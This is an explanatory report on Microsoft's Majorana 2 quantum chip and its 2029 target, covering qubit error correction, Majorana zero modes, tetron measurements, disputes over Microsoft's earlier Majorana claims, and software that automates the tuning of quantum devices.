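# Microsoft's Discovery AI agents, the Majorana 2 quantum chip and the 2029 target

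## What Microsoft announced in June 2026, and the ideas needed to follow it

Majorana 2 is an experimental quantum computing chip that Microsoft presented on 2 June 2026 at Build, its yearly conference for software developers. It succeeds Majorana 1, a chip from early 2025, and uses lead in place of the older chip's aluminium. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Majorana 2*, the new chip's qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) are 1,000 times more reliable than their predecessors, with a mean lifetime of 20 seconds. The company says it developed the chip with the help of Microsoft Discovery, its platform for running teams of AI agents on research and development work, which it made generally available the same day. Microsoft now expects to have a commercially valuable quantum computer by 2029. According to PostQuantum (2026), a website that covers the field, its previous target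 was 2033.

Microsoft's announcement makes three claims: AI agents helped its scientists build the chip, the chip's qubits are far better than the old ones, and a useful machine will arrive years sooner as a result. Any of these could be true without the others. Chetan Nayak, who heads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, combines them in one sentence of *Majorana 2*, writing that "this rapid progress, enabled by AI, has cut our timeline in half". The opening sentence of Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI helps Microsoft speed-up viable quantum computer* omits the qubits and directly credits an AI agent with helping to halve the development time.

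Microsoft's claims about the agents, the qubits and 2029 need to be judged separately because they depend on different evidence. To tell whether the agents helped, we need to know who did what in the laboratory and how long the same work would have taken without them. Whether the qubits improved depends on a measurement and on what the measured number represents. The 2029 date is a forecast, so it could be wrong even if everything it is based on is correct.

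### Qubits, errors and the cost of correcting them

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition and written as $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$. A measurement gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured. Describing $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers like $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each with a size and a sign (more exactly, a phase). A quantum algorithm is a series of operations that makes the contributions to wrong answers cancel and the contributions to right answers add up.

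Because the signs of a qubit's amplitudes matter as well as their sizes, a qubit can go wrong in two ways, where an ordinary bit has only one. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1. A phase flip turns $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$ into $\alpha|0\rangle - \beta|1\rangle$, which leaves the odds of reading 0 or 1 unchanged but spoils the later cancellation between amplitudes. A Z measurement distinguishes 0 from 1, so it catches bit flips. An X measurement distinguishes the equal mixture with a plus sign from the one with a minus sign, so it catches phase flips. A qubit needs protection against both errors, and protection against one may not help with the other.

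Today's qubits fail far too often for long calculations. Designers of quantum computers typically assume that about one physical operation in 1,000 goes wrong. RSA-2048 is a common encryption standard that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. Breaking it would require an error rate of around one in 100 trillion per qubit per step, according to *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), and nobody expects to build a physical component that reliable.

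Quantum error correction gets around this by spreading the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits. Engineers cannot keep three copies and take a vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Instead, they repeatedly measure relations among neighbouring physical qubits, such as whether they still agree. These measurements show where an error has probably occurred without revealing the information held in the logical qubit.

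The extra qubits bring extra faults of their own, so the method only pays if the parts are good enough to begin with. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the rule for codes of the kind they use:

$$p_L \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{\rm th}}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2}}$$

Here $p$ is the error rate of the physical parts, $p_{\rm th}$ is a threshold that depends on the code, $p_L$ is the error rate of the logical qubit, and $d$ is the code's distance, a measure of its redundancy. If $p$ is a tenth of the threshold, raising $d$ by two cuts the logical error rate by a factor of ten. If $p$ is above the threshold, adding qubits raises the logical error rate.

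Lavasani and colleagues work at Quantinuum, whose machines use electrically charged atoms as qubits. Their experiment measured how much the error rate falls when more physical qubits are used to make one logical qubit. With 13 physical qubits, the logical qubit failed about once in 1,800 rounds of checking. With 37 it failed about once in 26,000 rounds, and with 73 about once in 200,000. The last figure is rough because it rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Each increase in size cut the error rate by about a factor of 12, which is a very good result. But the best logical qubit still needed 73 physical qubits, and its error rate was hundreds of millions of times higher than breaking RSA-2048 requires.

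The whole calculation would need about 3 million physical qubits by the simplest estimate, in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026), which assumes 4,096 logical qubits made of 729 physical qubits each. Better circuits reduce the total. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, estimate just under one million physical qubits for 1,450 logical ones and a running time of 2.7 days, while the leading estimate in 2019 was about 20 million physical qubits. The error-correcting code and the hardware's error rate also matter a good deal. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses a newer family of codes and needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits if one operation in 1,000 fails, or as few as 53,000 if one in 10,000 does. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 cat qubits, which are designed to suppress bit flips.

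Microsoft has bet on high-quality qubits, because a qubit that rarely fails needs less correction. *Roadmap to fault tolerant quantum computation using topological qubit arrays* (2025), by its quantum team, uses "overhead" for both the number of physical qubits per logical qubit and the length of the checking sequence, and notes that both depend on how well the physical measurements perform. Size also matters, since a machine may need a million qubits. Microsoft gives its qubit's size as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a million would fit on about a square centimetre.

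### Superconductors, parity and Majorana zero modes

The hoped-for reliability comes from an unusual kind of superconductor. In ordinary superconductors, such as aluminium or lead at very low temperature, electrons bind into pairs that carry current without resistance. The minimum energy needed to break a pair is called the energy gap, so a larger gap makes pairs harder to break. Microsoft's devices run at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, where heat almost never supplies enough energy to break a pair, but stray radiation sometimes does. This leaves behind unpaired excitations called quasiparticles, which for present purposes behave like loose electrons.

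Parity is whether the number of electrons in a piece of superconductor is even or odd. An even number of electrons can all pair up, but an odd number leaves one unpaired, which normally raises the energy by at least the size of the gap. This makes parity a poor way to store a qubit, since the odd state can be identified by its higher energy and tends strongly to lose the extra electron.

*Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation* (Stanescu and Tewari, 2026) lists three ingredients for producing Majorana zero modes: a thin semiconductor wire in which an electron's motion strongly affects its spin, a superconductor in contact with the wire so that the wire's electrons pair up too, and a magnetic field. Theory predicts that at the right field and electron density, the wire will enter a "topological" phase, with a Majorana zero mode at each end.

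A Majorana zero mode is, mathematically, half of an ordinary electron state. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the modes at the two ends, $c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_1 + i\gamma_2)$ describes one complete slot for an electron. The slot holds $n = 0$ or $n = 1$ electrons, and the parity is $1 - 2n$, which is $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd. In an ideal, very long wire, filling the slot takes no energy (hence "zero mode"), so the even and odd states have the same energy and lack the difference that makes ordinary parity so fragile.

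More importantly, the information is no longer stored in one place. A fluctuating charge near the left end acts only on $\gamma_1$, but the parity depends on $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ together, so the charge can neither reveal the parity nor change it. Similarly, nobody can tell whether two torn pieces of paper match by looking at just one of them. A qubit made from separated Majorana zero modes, called a topological qubit, should therefore resist most local noise.

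The protection is only as good as the separation. Each mode is concentrated at its end of the wire but has a tail that reaches inwards, and where the tails overlap, the even and odd states again differ slightly in energy. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026), Microsoft's technical paper on the new chip, gives the size of this splitting deep in the topological phase as roughly

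$$E_M \sim \Delta_T \, e^{-L/\xi_T}$$

where $L$ is the length of the wire, $\xi_T$ is the distance over which the tails fade, and $\Delta_T$ is the topological gap, the energy needed to disturb the protected state. By this formula, a wire five fading lengths long has a splitting of about 1/150 of the gap. In a wire twice as long it is about 1/22,000. A larger gap also tends to shorten the tails, so it helps twice. The *Roadmap* predicts that errors will fall exponentially as the gap grows relative to the temperature and as the wire grows relative to the tails, which is a large part of the appeal: a modest improvement in the material should buy a large one in the qubit.

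However long the wire is, its parity flips at once if a stray quasiparticle enters the protected state or an electron leaves it. Physicists call this quasiparticle poisoning. The average time before a wire's parity flips unprompted is its parity lifetime. One source of stray quasiparticles is radiation that breaks electron pairs in the superconductor. The equipment around the qubit may be another. *Dynamics of Majorana tetron qubits under quasiparticle poisoning* (2026) models a device in contact with four external leads, like those experimenters use to probe and measure it, and treats these leads as the source of unwanted electrons.

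### The tetron and its two measurements

One such wire is not enough for a qubit, because the parity of an isolated wire is fixed as either even or odd, and no operation on the wire alone can put it into a superposition of the two. A tetron solves this problem by using four Majorana zero modes on one superconducting island. *Scalable Designs for Quasiparticle-Poisoning-Protected Topological Quantum Computation with Majorana Zero Modes* (2016) described several layouts, including a linear one, with all four modes along a single line, and the two-sided one that Microsoft now builds. In the two-sided layout, a short bridge of ordinary superconductor connects the midpoints of two parallel wires, each 3.5 micrometres long in Majorana 2. The shape is an H on its side, with one intended Majorana zero mode at each of its four tips.

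If the island as a whole holds an even number of electrons, its two wires are either both even or both odd. Those two states serve as the qubit's 0 and 1, and the qubit can be in a superposition of them because the total is the same in both. An island with no connection to ground also makes poisoning by stray electrons less likely, because adding even one electron to something so small takes a noticeable amount of energy.

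To read the qubit, the operators must measure a parity without touching the wires anywhere that would disturb it. They use quantum dots next to the tetron, which are small pockets of semiconductor that hold a controllable number of electrons. For a Z measurement, the operators use voltages to connect a dot to both ends of one wire. This forms a closed loop in which an electron can pass between the dot and the wire at either end. The two routes interfere in a way that depends on the wire's parity. This interference slightly shifts the dot's energy, which changes its response to a high-frequency electrical signal. The instrument records one value for even parity and another for odd. Because the total parity is fixed, the reading for one wire also gives the parity of the other.

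An X measurement works the same way on a different loop. The dots now connect to one end of the upper wire and the neighbouring end of the lower wire, and the bridge closes the loop. The measurement gives the joint parity of two modes on different wires. In Stanescu and Tewari's notation, with modes 1 and 2 on the upper wire and 3 and 4 on the lower, $Z = i\gamma_1\gamma_2$ and $X = i\gamma_1\gamma_3$. Because the two share $\gamma_1$, the algebra of these modes implies that a state with a definite Z value cannot have a definite X value.

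The *Roadmap* compares this to the Stern–Gerlach experiment of the 1920s, in which a magnet split a beam of atoms in two according to the direction of their spin. A second magnet with the same orientation does not split either beam again, but one pointing a different way can split it in half. A working tetron should behave similarly. Two X measurements in a row should agree, and an X measurement straight after a Z measurement should give either result with equal probability. Microsoft's team proposes to score devices on these sequences. If the readings are random, repeated measurements of the same kind will disagree half the time. If the supposed X and Z measurements are actually the same measurement, the second will always repeat the first instead of doing so half the time.

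Most quantum computers act on their qubits with precisely timed pulses and measure them at the end. Microsoft's design computes mostly through measurements. According to *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron Device* (2025), a paper by the same team, X and Z measurements are the only single-qubit operations that error correction requires. Joint measurements link pairs of qubits. A general-purpose machine also needs one further kind of operation, which lacks the topological protection.

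The two kinds of error described earlier have different physical causes. *Error model for X and Z measurement loops in Majorana Tetrons*, a conference abstract, reports that poisoning from outside limits the Z measurement and that the overlap of Majorana modes in wires of finite length limits the X measurement. The overlap causes an energy splitting that depends on the parities Z measures, so it leaves a Z value unchanged but makes an X value drift. A tetron therefore has two parity lifetimes, one for Z and one for X, which can be very different. The 20 seconds in the announcement is a Z lifetime.

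### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan a series of steps, use tools and act on the results. The tools may be a search through old laboratory records, a physics simulation or the software that controls an instrument. The model writes an instruction, the tool carries it out and the output goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or a person steps in. The model need not do the numerical work itself, and often the agent runs a conventional optimisation program and reads the answer.

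Microsoft says the teams of agents on Discovery work in this kind of loop under human guidance, reviewing existing knowledge, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and learning from the results. Work on a tetron has many uses for such a loop. One is tuning, which means finding the voltages and magnetic field at which both wires enter the topological phase and the device's loops respond properly. This has to be done before anyone can measure a parity. Microsoft says that tuning involves hundreds of settings and that it gave this task, among others, to agents.

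## 2018 to 2025: Microsoft's earlier Majorana claims and the Majorana 1 chip

No single measurement shows conclusively that a wire has entered the topological phase, and Microsoft and its partners have changed their method of testing for it more than once since 2018. Their first attempt ended in a retraction, and physicists outside the company have disputed the later ones. New Majorana results from Microsoft therefore now meet more suspicion than most hardware announcements.

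### The 2018 conductance paper and its retraction

The first attempt came from a Microsoft-backed group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Its leader, Leo Kouwenhoven, had found hints of Majorana zero modes in 2012, and Microsoft hired him in 2016. In 2018 the group published *Quantized Majorana conductance* in Nature.

The experimenters put a metal contact at the end of a wire, with a thin barrier in between, and measured the conductance, which is how much current flows for a given voltage. Near zero voltage, a single electron from the contact has too little energy to enter the superconductor. It can get in only together with a second electron, so charge crosses two electrons at a time. An ordinary barrier makes this rare. A Majorana zero mode at the end of the wire should make it happen every time, however high the barrier, and at a low enough temperature the conductance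 should then be

$$G = \frac{2e^2}{h} \approx 77.5\ \text{microsiemens}$$

where $e$ is the charge of an electron and $h$ is Planck's constant. A graph of conductance against voltage should have a peak at zero voltage (a "zero-bias peak"), and its top should stay at this height while the experimenters vary the settings. The Delft group reported plateaus at this value and interpreted them as evidence of Majorana zero modes, as the *Retraction Note* (2021) recalls. Other groups had already seen zero-bias peaks. The exact height made the 2018 paper more convincing, because it seemed that an ordinary state could reach it only by coincidence.

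Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and Vincent Mourik of the University of New South Wales compared the raw data with the published figures and found that they did not match. In April 2020 Nature warned readers that the authors had reported problems with their data processing, according to *Expression of Concern about Quantized Majorana conductance publication* (2020), a notice from QuTech, Delft's quantum research institute. The authors then rechecked the raw data and rebuilt the set-up to recalibrate it. The corrected results did not support a quantized conductance. On 8 March 2021 the authors retracted the paper and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour", Physics World reported.

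The university had asked four outside physicists to examine the case. They found that the authors had selected data that supported the effect they were looking for, according to QuTech's *Retraction Nature article Quantized Majorana conductance* (2021). A year later the university's board ruled that Kouwenhoven and the first author, Hao Zhang, had been partly negligent and partly "culpably negligent", but had not violated scientific integrity, according to QuTech's *Negligence in Nature article on quantized Majorana conductance* (2022). Another Nature paper from this line of research was retracted that spring. Its authors had found unjustified deletions and cropping in several figures while preparing their data for release, according to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Authors retract second Majorana paper from Nature* (2022).

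Microsoft's recent chips use different wires and a different kind of measurement, so the retractions are not direct evidence against them. But the retractions help explain why critics now check the raw data first.

### The Topological Gap Protocol

Sixteen days after the 2021 retraction, *Protocol to identify a topological superconducting phase in a three-terminal device* (Pikulin, van Heck and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test to replace the search for peaks. Pikulin, van Heck and their colleagues worked at Microsoft's laboratories in the United States, Delft and Copenhagen. Their test, the Topological Gap Protocol, gives a yes or no answer according to rules fixed in advance, which leaves the experimenter less room to pick favourable data.

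They accepted that zero-bias peaks prove little on their own. Impurities or a gradual change in the electric potential can also produce an Andreev bound state, an ordinary low-energy state in a superconducting device, at zero energy near the end of a wire. The resulting peak can even have the height $2e^2/h$, so the match that had made the 2018 result persuasive is less unlikely than it seemed. Someone with enough voltages to adjust can probably find a setting with such peaks at both ends of the wire.

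The protocol therefore looks for the transition into the topological phase as well as for signs of the phase itself. A wire can enter the phase only if its energy gap closes and then reopens. In an ideal wire the gap closes when

$$V_x = \sqrt{\mu^2 + \Delta_{\rm ind}^2}$$

where $V_x$ is the energy that the magnetic field gives to an electron's spin, $\mu$ depends on the electron density and $\Delta_{\rm ind}$ is the gap that the neighbouring superconductor induces in the wire. Below this value of $V_x$ the wire is an ordinary superconductor, and above it the wire is topological. For an induced gap of 129 microelectronvolts (µeV), which Microsoft later measured in one device, the field has to be roughly one tesla or more.

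To see the gap close, the experimenters need a device with three contacts: one at each end of the wire and one that connects the superconductor to ground. If they apply a voltage and measure the current at the same end, they get the local conductance, which shows the zero-bias peaks and tells them about states near that end. If they apply the voltage at one end and measure the current at the other, a signal appears only when electrons can travel the whole length of the wire. Electrons can't do this at energies inside the gap, so the lowest voltage that produces this non-local signal is a measure of the gap.

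The slow, precise way of measuring conductance takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per data point, and a fine scan of every setting could take weeks. Pikulin and colleagues split the work into two stages for this reason, with a fast search before the careful measurement:

1. The experimenters calibrate a fast radio-frequency measurement against the slow one at both ends of the wire.
2. They use the fast measurement to scan the magnetic field, the voltage that sets the electron density and the voltages that control the barriers, and they record every zero-bias peak.
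3. They group the peaks and keep only the regions of the map where peaks occur at both ends. This completes the first stage.
4. In each of those regions they measure the local and non-local conductances slowly and work out the gap at every point.
5. They look for an area that has peaks at both ends and an open gap inside, with the gap closed along its boundary. If they find one, the device passes.

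In later versions, the peaks must also persist when the barriers change. The designers set the rules to reject wires that only appear topological, and accepted that some topological wires would fail as a result.

Microsoft's team applied the test to real wires in *InAs-Al Hybrid Devices Passing the Topological Gap Protocol* (2022). The wires were about 3 micrometres long and made from the semiconductor indium arsenide, with a strip of aluminium on top. Four devices passed and two similar ones failed, which the team attributed to chance differences in impurities. The largest topological gaps in the four were between 20 and 60 µeV, while the gap of the aluminium was 295 µeV.

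Even a pass is indirect evidence, since none of these measurements detects the topological phase itself. To estimate how often a pass is wrong, the team simulated hundreds of devices with different amounts of disorder, calculated whether each wire was topological, and compared the answer with the protocol's. They found no false positives, which implied with 95% confidence that at most 8% of passes would be wrong. This figure holds for real devices only if the simulations resemble them closely enough. Other laboratories would struggle to check by building the same device, because the team withheld the thicknesses of key layers and other details as Microsoft's intellectual property.

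### Legg's criticism of the protocol

Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, published a critique of the protocol in February 2025. Microsoft's team answered in April with *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025). Some of the dispute is minor. Legg noticed that the team had analysed the simulated devices with a slightly different setting from the one used for real devices. The team agreed, reran the simulations with the matching setting and found one false positive among roughly 700 candidate regions.

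The range of the data matters more, because whether a device passes can depend on which magnetic fields and voltages the experimenters include. Legg argued that they could get the result they wanted by choosing the right range. The team replied that nobody can steer the outcome, because they analyse each data set whole and only after collecting it. They also tested the effect in simulations by lowering the highest field from 3 tesla to 2.5, and more than 80% of the candidate regions still passed. In a related check, all 39 regions that passed were correct, although a sample of that size can only show that the error rate is probably below 9%. By the team's own figures, false positives stay rare when the range changes, but a particular region's result sometimes changes with it.

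Legg's other main objection was to how the team counted correct results. In the simulations, a region that passed was a "true positive" if even one point in it met the criteria and was topological. Legg argued that this inflates the protocol's success, because regions can be partly topological and partly ordinary. The team replied that the protocol only has to find the right region, and further measurements can then locate the best point within it.

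That is a reasonable standard for a tuning aid, but it weakens the 8% figure as evidence about any particular operating point. Legg claimed the definition made 37.7% of all settings count as topological. The team put the typical share at 11% and explained that 37% was the share among settings that had already passed the first stage. Even so, if more than a third of the points in the second stage are topological, a region with many points will sometimes contain one by chance. Neighbouring points tend to be alike, so the size of this effect is hard to judge without redoing the simulations.

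Both sides agree that the result depends on how the test is set up, but they disagree about how strong the evidence from a pass is. In 2022 the team said that passing meant a device was very probably in the topological phase. In their April 2025 reply they still held that view, but said that the protocol was meant for tuning devices and that critics had misunderstood this.

### February 2025: the Nature paper and the Majorana 1 announcement

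By then the team had used the protocol to choose operating points for a new experiment, which Nature published in February 2025 as *Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices*. In the experiment, a quantum dot was connected to both ends of a single wire, forming a loop much like the one for a tetron's Z measurement. The team monitored the dot's capacitance, a measure of how readily it takes on charge. The capacitance jumped back and forth between two values about one femtofarad apart, a pattern known as a random telegraph signal.

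The pattern appeared and disappeared as the team varied the magnetic flux through the loop. It repeated each time the flux changed by $h/2e$, as theory predicts for interference around such a loop. The team interpreted the jumps as flips in the parity of a state in the wire. According to Microsoft, the parity flipped about once a millisecond on average, and a single reading was wrong about 1% of the time.

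They also checked for a more mundane cause, since random telegraph signals are common in small electronic devices. The periodic signal vanished when they cut the loop, lowered the magnetic field, changed the voltage on the wire or injected quasiparticles. They saw it again in a repeat run on the same device and in a second device.

All this is good evidence that the instrument measured the parity of a state in the wire. It doesn't establish what kind of state, because an Andreev bound state can also have an even or odd number of electrons. Nature published the referees' reports with the paper, in a file that includes a statement that the results are not evidence for Majorana zero modes in the devices.

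On the same day, Microsoft presented Majorana 1 as "the world's first quantum processor powered by topological qubits". The company said its researchers could now create and control Majorana zero modes on demand, and had placed eight topological qubits on a chip designed to hold a million. It also called the foundational technology proven and cited its place in the final phase of a benchmarking programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

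The Nature paper could not have supported these claims by itself. It covered one of the two kinds of measurement a tetron needs, on a single wire, and an isolated wire cannot hold a qubit. Microsoft also relied on data it had shown at a scientific meeting, including the X measurement, which it said completed a demonstration of measurement-based control. Physicists who had not attended had no paper in which to check these data. The Nature paper also came with an explicit warning against the conclusion Microsoft drew.

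Legg then examined the conductance data behind the Nature paper and submitted a critique, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, to the journal in March 2025. Nature accepted it in April 2026, to appear with a reply from Microsoft. Legg argues that the wires may not have had a proper superconducting gap at the settings where the team read the parity. For one device, the protocol gives a gap at one barrier setting and no gap at another, and the Nature paper had shown only the favourable result. The conductance curves also have a lot of structure at low energies, where a clean gap would leave them nearly flat apart from the peak at zero. Legg sees signs of accidental quantum dots in these curves.

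Legg also found two faults in how the team had applied the protocol. Their plotting code highlighted only the largest passing region, and their analysis treated the voltage range as symmetric around zero although it had one extra data point on the negative side. With both corrected, the map for one device shows several passing regions, and the team had read the parity in one of the smaller ones. A referee had asked whether the method had failed anywhere else, and the team had answered that theirs was the only passing region within the range they explored, which Legg considers inaccurate. The team says this was true of the range they used for the parity measurement, which had a fixed magnetic field. They acknowledge that the extra data point was a bug, but calculate that fixing it changes the gap by less than 5 µeV at more than 96% of points. Because the gaps are a few tens of µeV and the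 pass threshold is sharp, changes of that size can create a new passing region, as happened here.

Microsoft's reply to Legg relies mainly on the parity signal. If there were many states near zero energy, each would contribute to the dot's capacitance with a different phase, and the contributions would largely cancel. A stable signal with two clear values therefore suggests a gap, regardless of the conductance curves. The team adds that its barriers were fairly open, which can broaden a single state so that it resembles many. Legg had anticipated this argument, and objects that the protocol assumes nearly closed barriers. Legg also objects that using the parity signal to establish the gap reverses the order of evidence in the original paper.

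The order seems less important than what the signal can establish. The team has a fairly strong argument against a wire with no gap at all, and Legg does not offer a worked-out model that reproduces the signal. But in its April 2025 response, the team said that any explanation of the signal needs a state that is close to zero energy, connects the two ends of the loop, stands apart from other states and is about equally electron-like and hole-like. None of these conditions requires the state to be topological. If the protocol served only as a tuning tool, as the team now insists in its reply, it cannot show that the state is topological either.

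### July 2025: two measurements on a tetron

In July 2025 Microsoft's team released measurements on a complete tetron in *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron*. The device had the same H shape as Majorana 2, but in aluminium, with five quantum dots for the readings. An extension of the bridge grounded the whole structure so that the team could run the Topological Gap Protocol on it. Because it was grounded, the device lacked the extra protection against stray electrons that an isolated island has.

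The team tuned both wires with the protocol and chose a field of 2.3 tesla, at which both passed. They closed off the contacts, formed the X loop and recorded the signal, then broke this loop and formed the Z loop. Each loop produced a random telegraph signal that came and went as they varied a small additional magnetic field, with a period of 1.2 millitesla for X and 1.1 for Z. The loops each have an area of about 1.75 square micrometres, for which a flux of $h/2e$ corresponds to 1.2 millitesla, so the periods fit the intended loops well.

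| Measurement | Average time between flips | Chance that two successive readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Z (parity of one wire) | 12.4 milliseconds | 0.5% |
| X (joint parity across both wires) | 14.5 microseconds | 16% |

The Z lifetime was about ten times longer than in the Nature experiment, possibly because of better shielding and filtering. This is the aluminium figure to compare with Majorana 2's 20 seconds. The X lifetime was about 850 times shorter than the Z lifetime. About one in six pairs of X readings disagreed, whereas random readings would disagree half the time.

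The team attributes the Z flips to outside poisoning and the X flips to Majorana overlap. They point to overlap mainly because the X signal changed markedly when they adjusted the voltages on the wires, which should strongly affect the overlap but have much less effect on the topological gap. Stanescu and Tewari also consider overlap the likely cause of the difference between the two lifetimes.

This explanation is plausible, but the wires are so short that they would offer little topological protection even if Majorana modes are present. They are only a little longer than the distance over which the modes fade, while the team estimates that fault-tolerant computing needs wires about ten times that distance. Lengthening the wires from one to ten times that distance would make the exponential factor in the energy splitting about 8,000 times smaller.

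The X lifetime may also be a poorer guide to a working qubit's performance than it appears. The team measured it with a quantum dot connected to the tetron, and this connection separates the two X states in energy, which helps keep the qubit in whichever one it occupies. According to *Measurement-induced enhancement of the $X$-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* (2026), a theoretical study, an isolated tetron lacks this protection and is more exposed to slow electrical noise. Its quantum superpositions could then decay much faster than the measured lifetime suggests.

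*Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron* is also more cautious than the February announcement about what the device is. The team concedes that "one cannot rule out non-topological explanations", since finely tuned models with ordinary states can give similar results. They argue that such tuning becomes less plausible as the devices grow more complex and the errors fall. In February, Microsoft had described the X and Z measurements as orthogonal, as a working tetron requires, but in the paper the team still had to confirm this, as the next step, with rapid sequences of the two measurements. They had shown that the two loops behave differently, which is necessary for a qubit but not enough.

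The experiment also indicates how much work tuning takes. The clearest X signal spanned only tens of microvolts in the voltages on the two wires. The best setting drifted by about 100 microvolts over up to five days, so the team could not rely on returning to an earlier setting. They explored only a small part of the region that passed the protocol, at a single value of the main magnetic field.

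## 2020 to 2026: published experiments in which software tuned quantum devices

Semiconductor qubits often work only within a range of settings as narrow and unstable as that of Microsoft's 2025 tetron, and several laboratories now use software to find those settings. Early in 2026 a group from Oxford and Basel published a program that, without human help, takes a qubit from zero voltage to working order in about a day and a half. In June a group in Beijing reported that a language-model agent had calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a chip in under five hours. None of the devices was a tetron, but the experiments were done outside Microsoft and most include timings, so they are a useful guide to how much automation could have helped the company.

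### Why tuning is hard

Experimenters control a semiconductor device with small metal electrodes called gates. The voltage on a gate raises or lowers the energy of nearby electrons. Some gates hold electrons in a quantum dot, and others set how easily electrons get in and out. Each gate also affects the regions its neighbours are supposed to control, so correcting one setting tends to spoil another.

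Settings that work on one device may fail on the next, because the chips contain different defects and trapped charges. Moon, Lennon and colleagues measured this variation between two devices of similar design in *Machine learning enables completely automatic tuning of a quantum device* (2020). Each gate's strength differed between the two devices, as did its effect on other gates' regions. Warming a single device and cooling it again also shifted the settings that worked. According to *Overcoming configuration bottleneck* (2026), they can also shift while a device is running.

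In *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit*, Schuff, Carballido and colleagues (2026) used a device with five voltages to set. They estimate that the settings that produced qubits made up about two ten-millionths of the range they had to search.

To see why nobody can simply try everything, suppose a device has ten gates and the experimenters want to test 20 voltages on each. The number of combinations is

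$$20^{10} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{13}$$

At one measurement per second, this would take about 325,000 years. Twenty voltages per gate is also too coarse. Over the two-volt range that Moon and colleagues searched, the steps would be about 100 millivolts, but the team had to find its target to within a few tens of millivolts. Halving the step size would multiply the number of combinations by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

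Splitting the problem into smaller parts greatly reduces the number of measurements. If the ten gates formed five independent pairs, the experimenters could tune one pair at a time with $5 \times 20^2 = 2{,}000$ measurements, or about half an hour of work. Real gates are not independent, but software can measure how much each gate disturbs its neighbours and change several voltages together to cancel the disturbance.

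Moon and colleagues also used some simple physics. With strongly negative voltages on the gates of their device, no current flows, and with voltages near zero it flows freely. Quantum dots can form only near the boundary between these two regions, so their program searches the boundary and ignores nearly everything else:

1. It chooses a direction and changes all the voltages together until the current stops, which gives one point on the boundary.
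2. It fits a statistical model to the points found so far and predicts where the rest of the boundary lies. Later sweeps can then start close to it.
3. At each new point it makes a quick scan for the peaks in current that quantum dots produce. If there are none, it moves on.
4. If there are peaks, it makes a coarse map of the current against two voltages. It makes a fine map, which takes about eight times as long, only if the coarse one looks promising.
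5. It uses the results to favour parts of the boundary where peaks are likely.

The program needed a median of 2.8 hours to find a pair of quantum dots on a device with eight gates and 1.1 hours on one with seven. The team estimates that random testing would have taken about 180 times as long. Experienced people need about three hours for a similar device, nearly the same as the program's time with eight gates. The program's time fell to 0.6 hours when the physicists used their knowledge of the device to make gates with similar functions share a voltage, which cut the eight settings to four.

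### From zero voltage to a working spin qubit

Schuff and colleagues automated the remaining steps from a pair of quantum dots to a spin qubit, which stores 0 and 1 in the direction of a particle's spin. Their program tuned a germanium-silicon nanowire in four stages, starting with every gate at zero. It first formed two dots with a boundary search similar to the one from 2020. It then adjusted the barriers around the dots by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next setting. Next it looked for places where two spins block the current at zero magnetic field but not at a higher one, an effect that makes the qubit readable. Finally it searched for the voltages and microwave pulse that make the qubit swing back and forth between 0 and 1. Each stage produced a ranked list of candidates, and if the best one failed at a later stage, the program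 went back and tried the next.

Ten of 13 runs ended with a working qubit, after a median of 34 hours. The other three ran for between 56 and 95 hours before they reached a limit on the search. Schuff and colleagues say the same job typically takes human experts weeks or months. This is a general estimate and not a timed comparison, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Part of the saving comes from running overnight, since 34 hours is a little over four eight-hour working days. The timings also leave out preparation. Neural networks judged many of the measurements, and the team had labelled 2,302 examples by hand to train just one of them.

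Almost all of the 34 hours was spent measuring small currents rather than computing, so faster measurements should save more time than better software. Carlsson, Saez-Mollejo and colleagues (2025), in *Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control*, replaced the current measurements with radio-frequency ones, which Microsoft also uses for fast scans. Their program checked 26 places in the voltage map of a germanium device where a charge can move between two dots, and it found qubits at 12 of them in a single run of under 17 hours. Successful searches took a median of 15 minutes, while the program spent about 13 hours on places where it found no qubits. The 15-minute median is not directly comparable with Schuff's 34 hours because Carlsson and colleagues started with the two dots already formed.

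### Kitaev chains, the closest relatives of Microsoft's wires

A Kitaev chain is a row of quantum dots joined by short superconducting links. In theory, a long chain has a Majorana zero mode at each end, as a topological wire does, but its builders can adjust each link separately.

Even two dots can have a pair of Majorana-like modes if two processes are equally strong. In one, an electron crosses from one dot to the other, with strength $t$. In the other, an electron pair from the superconductor splits, and one electron enters each dot, with strength $\Delta$. The modes appear at a "sweet spot" where $t = \Delta$. Physicists call them poor man's Majoranas because they depend on precise tuning and lack the protection of a long chain.

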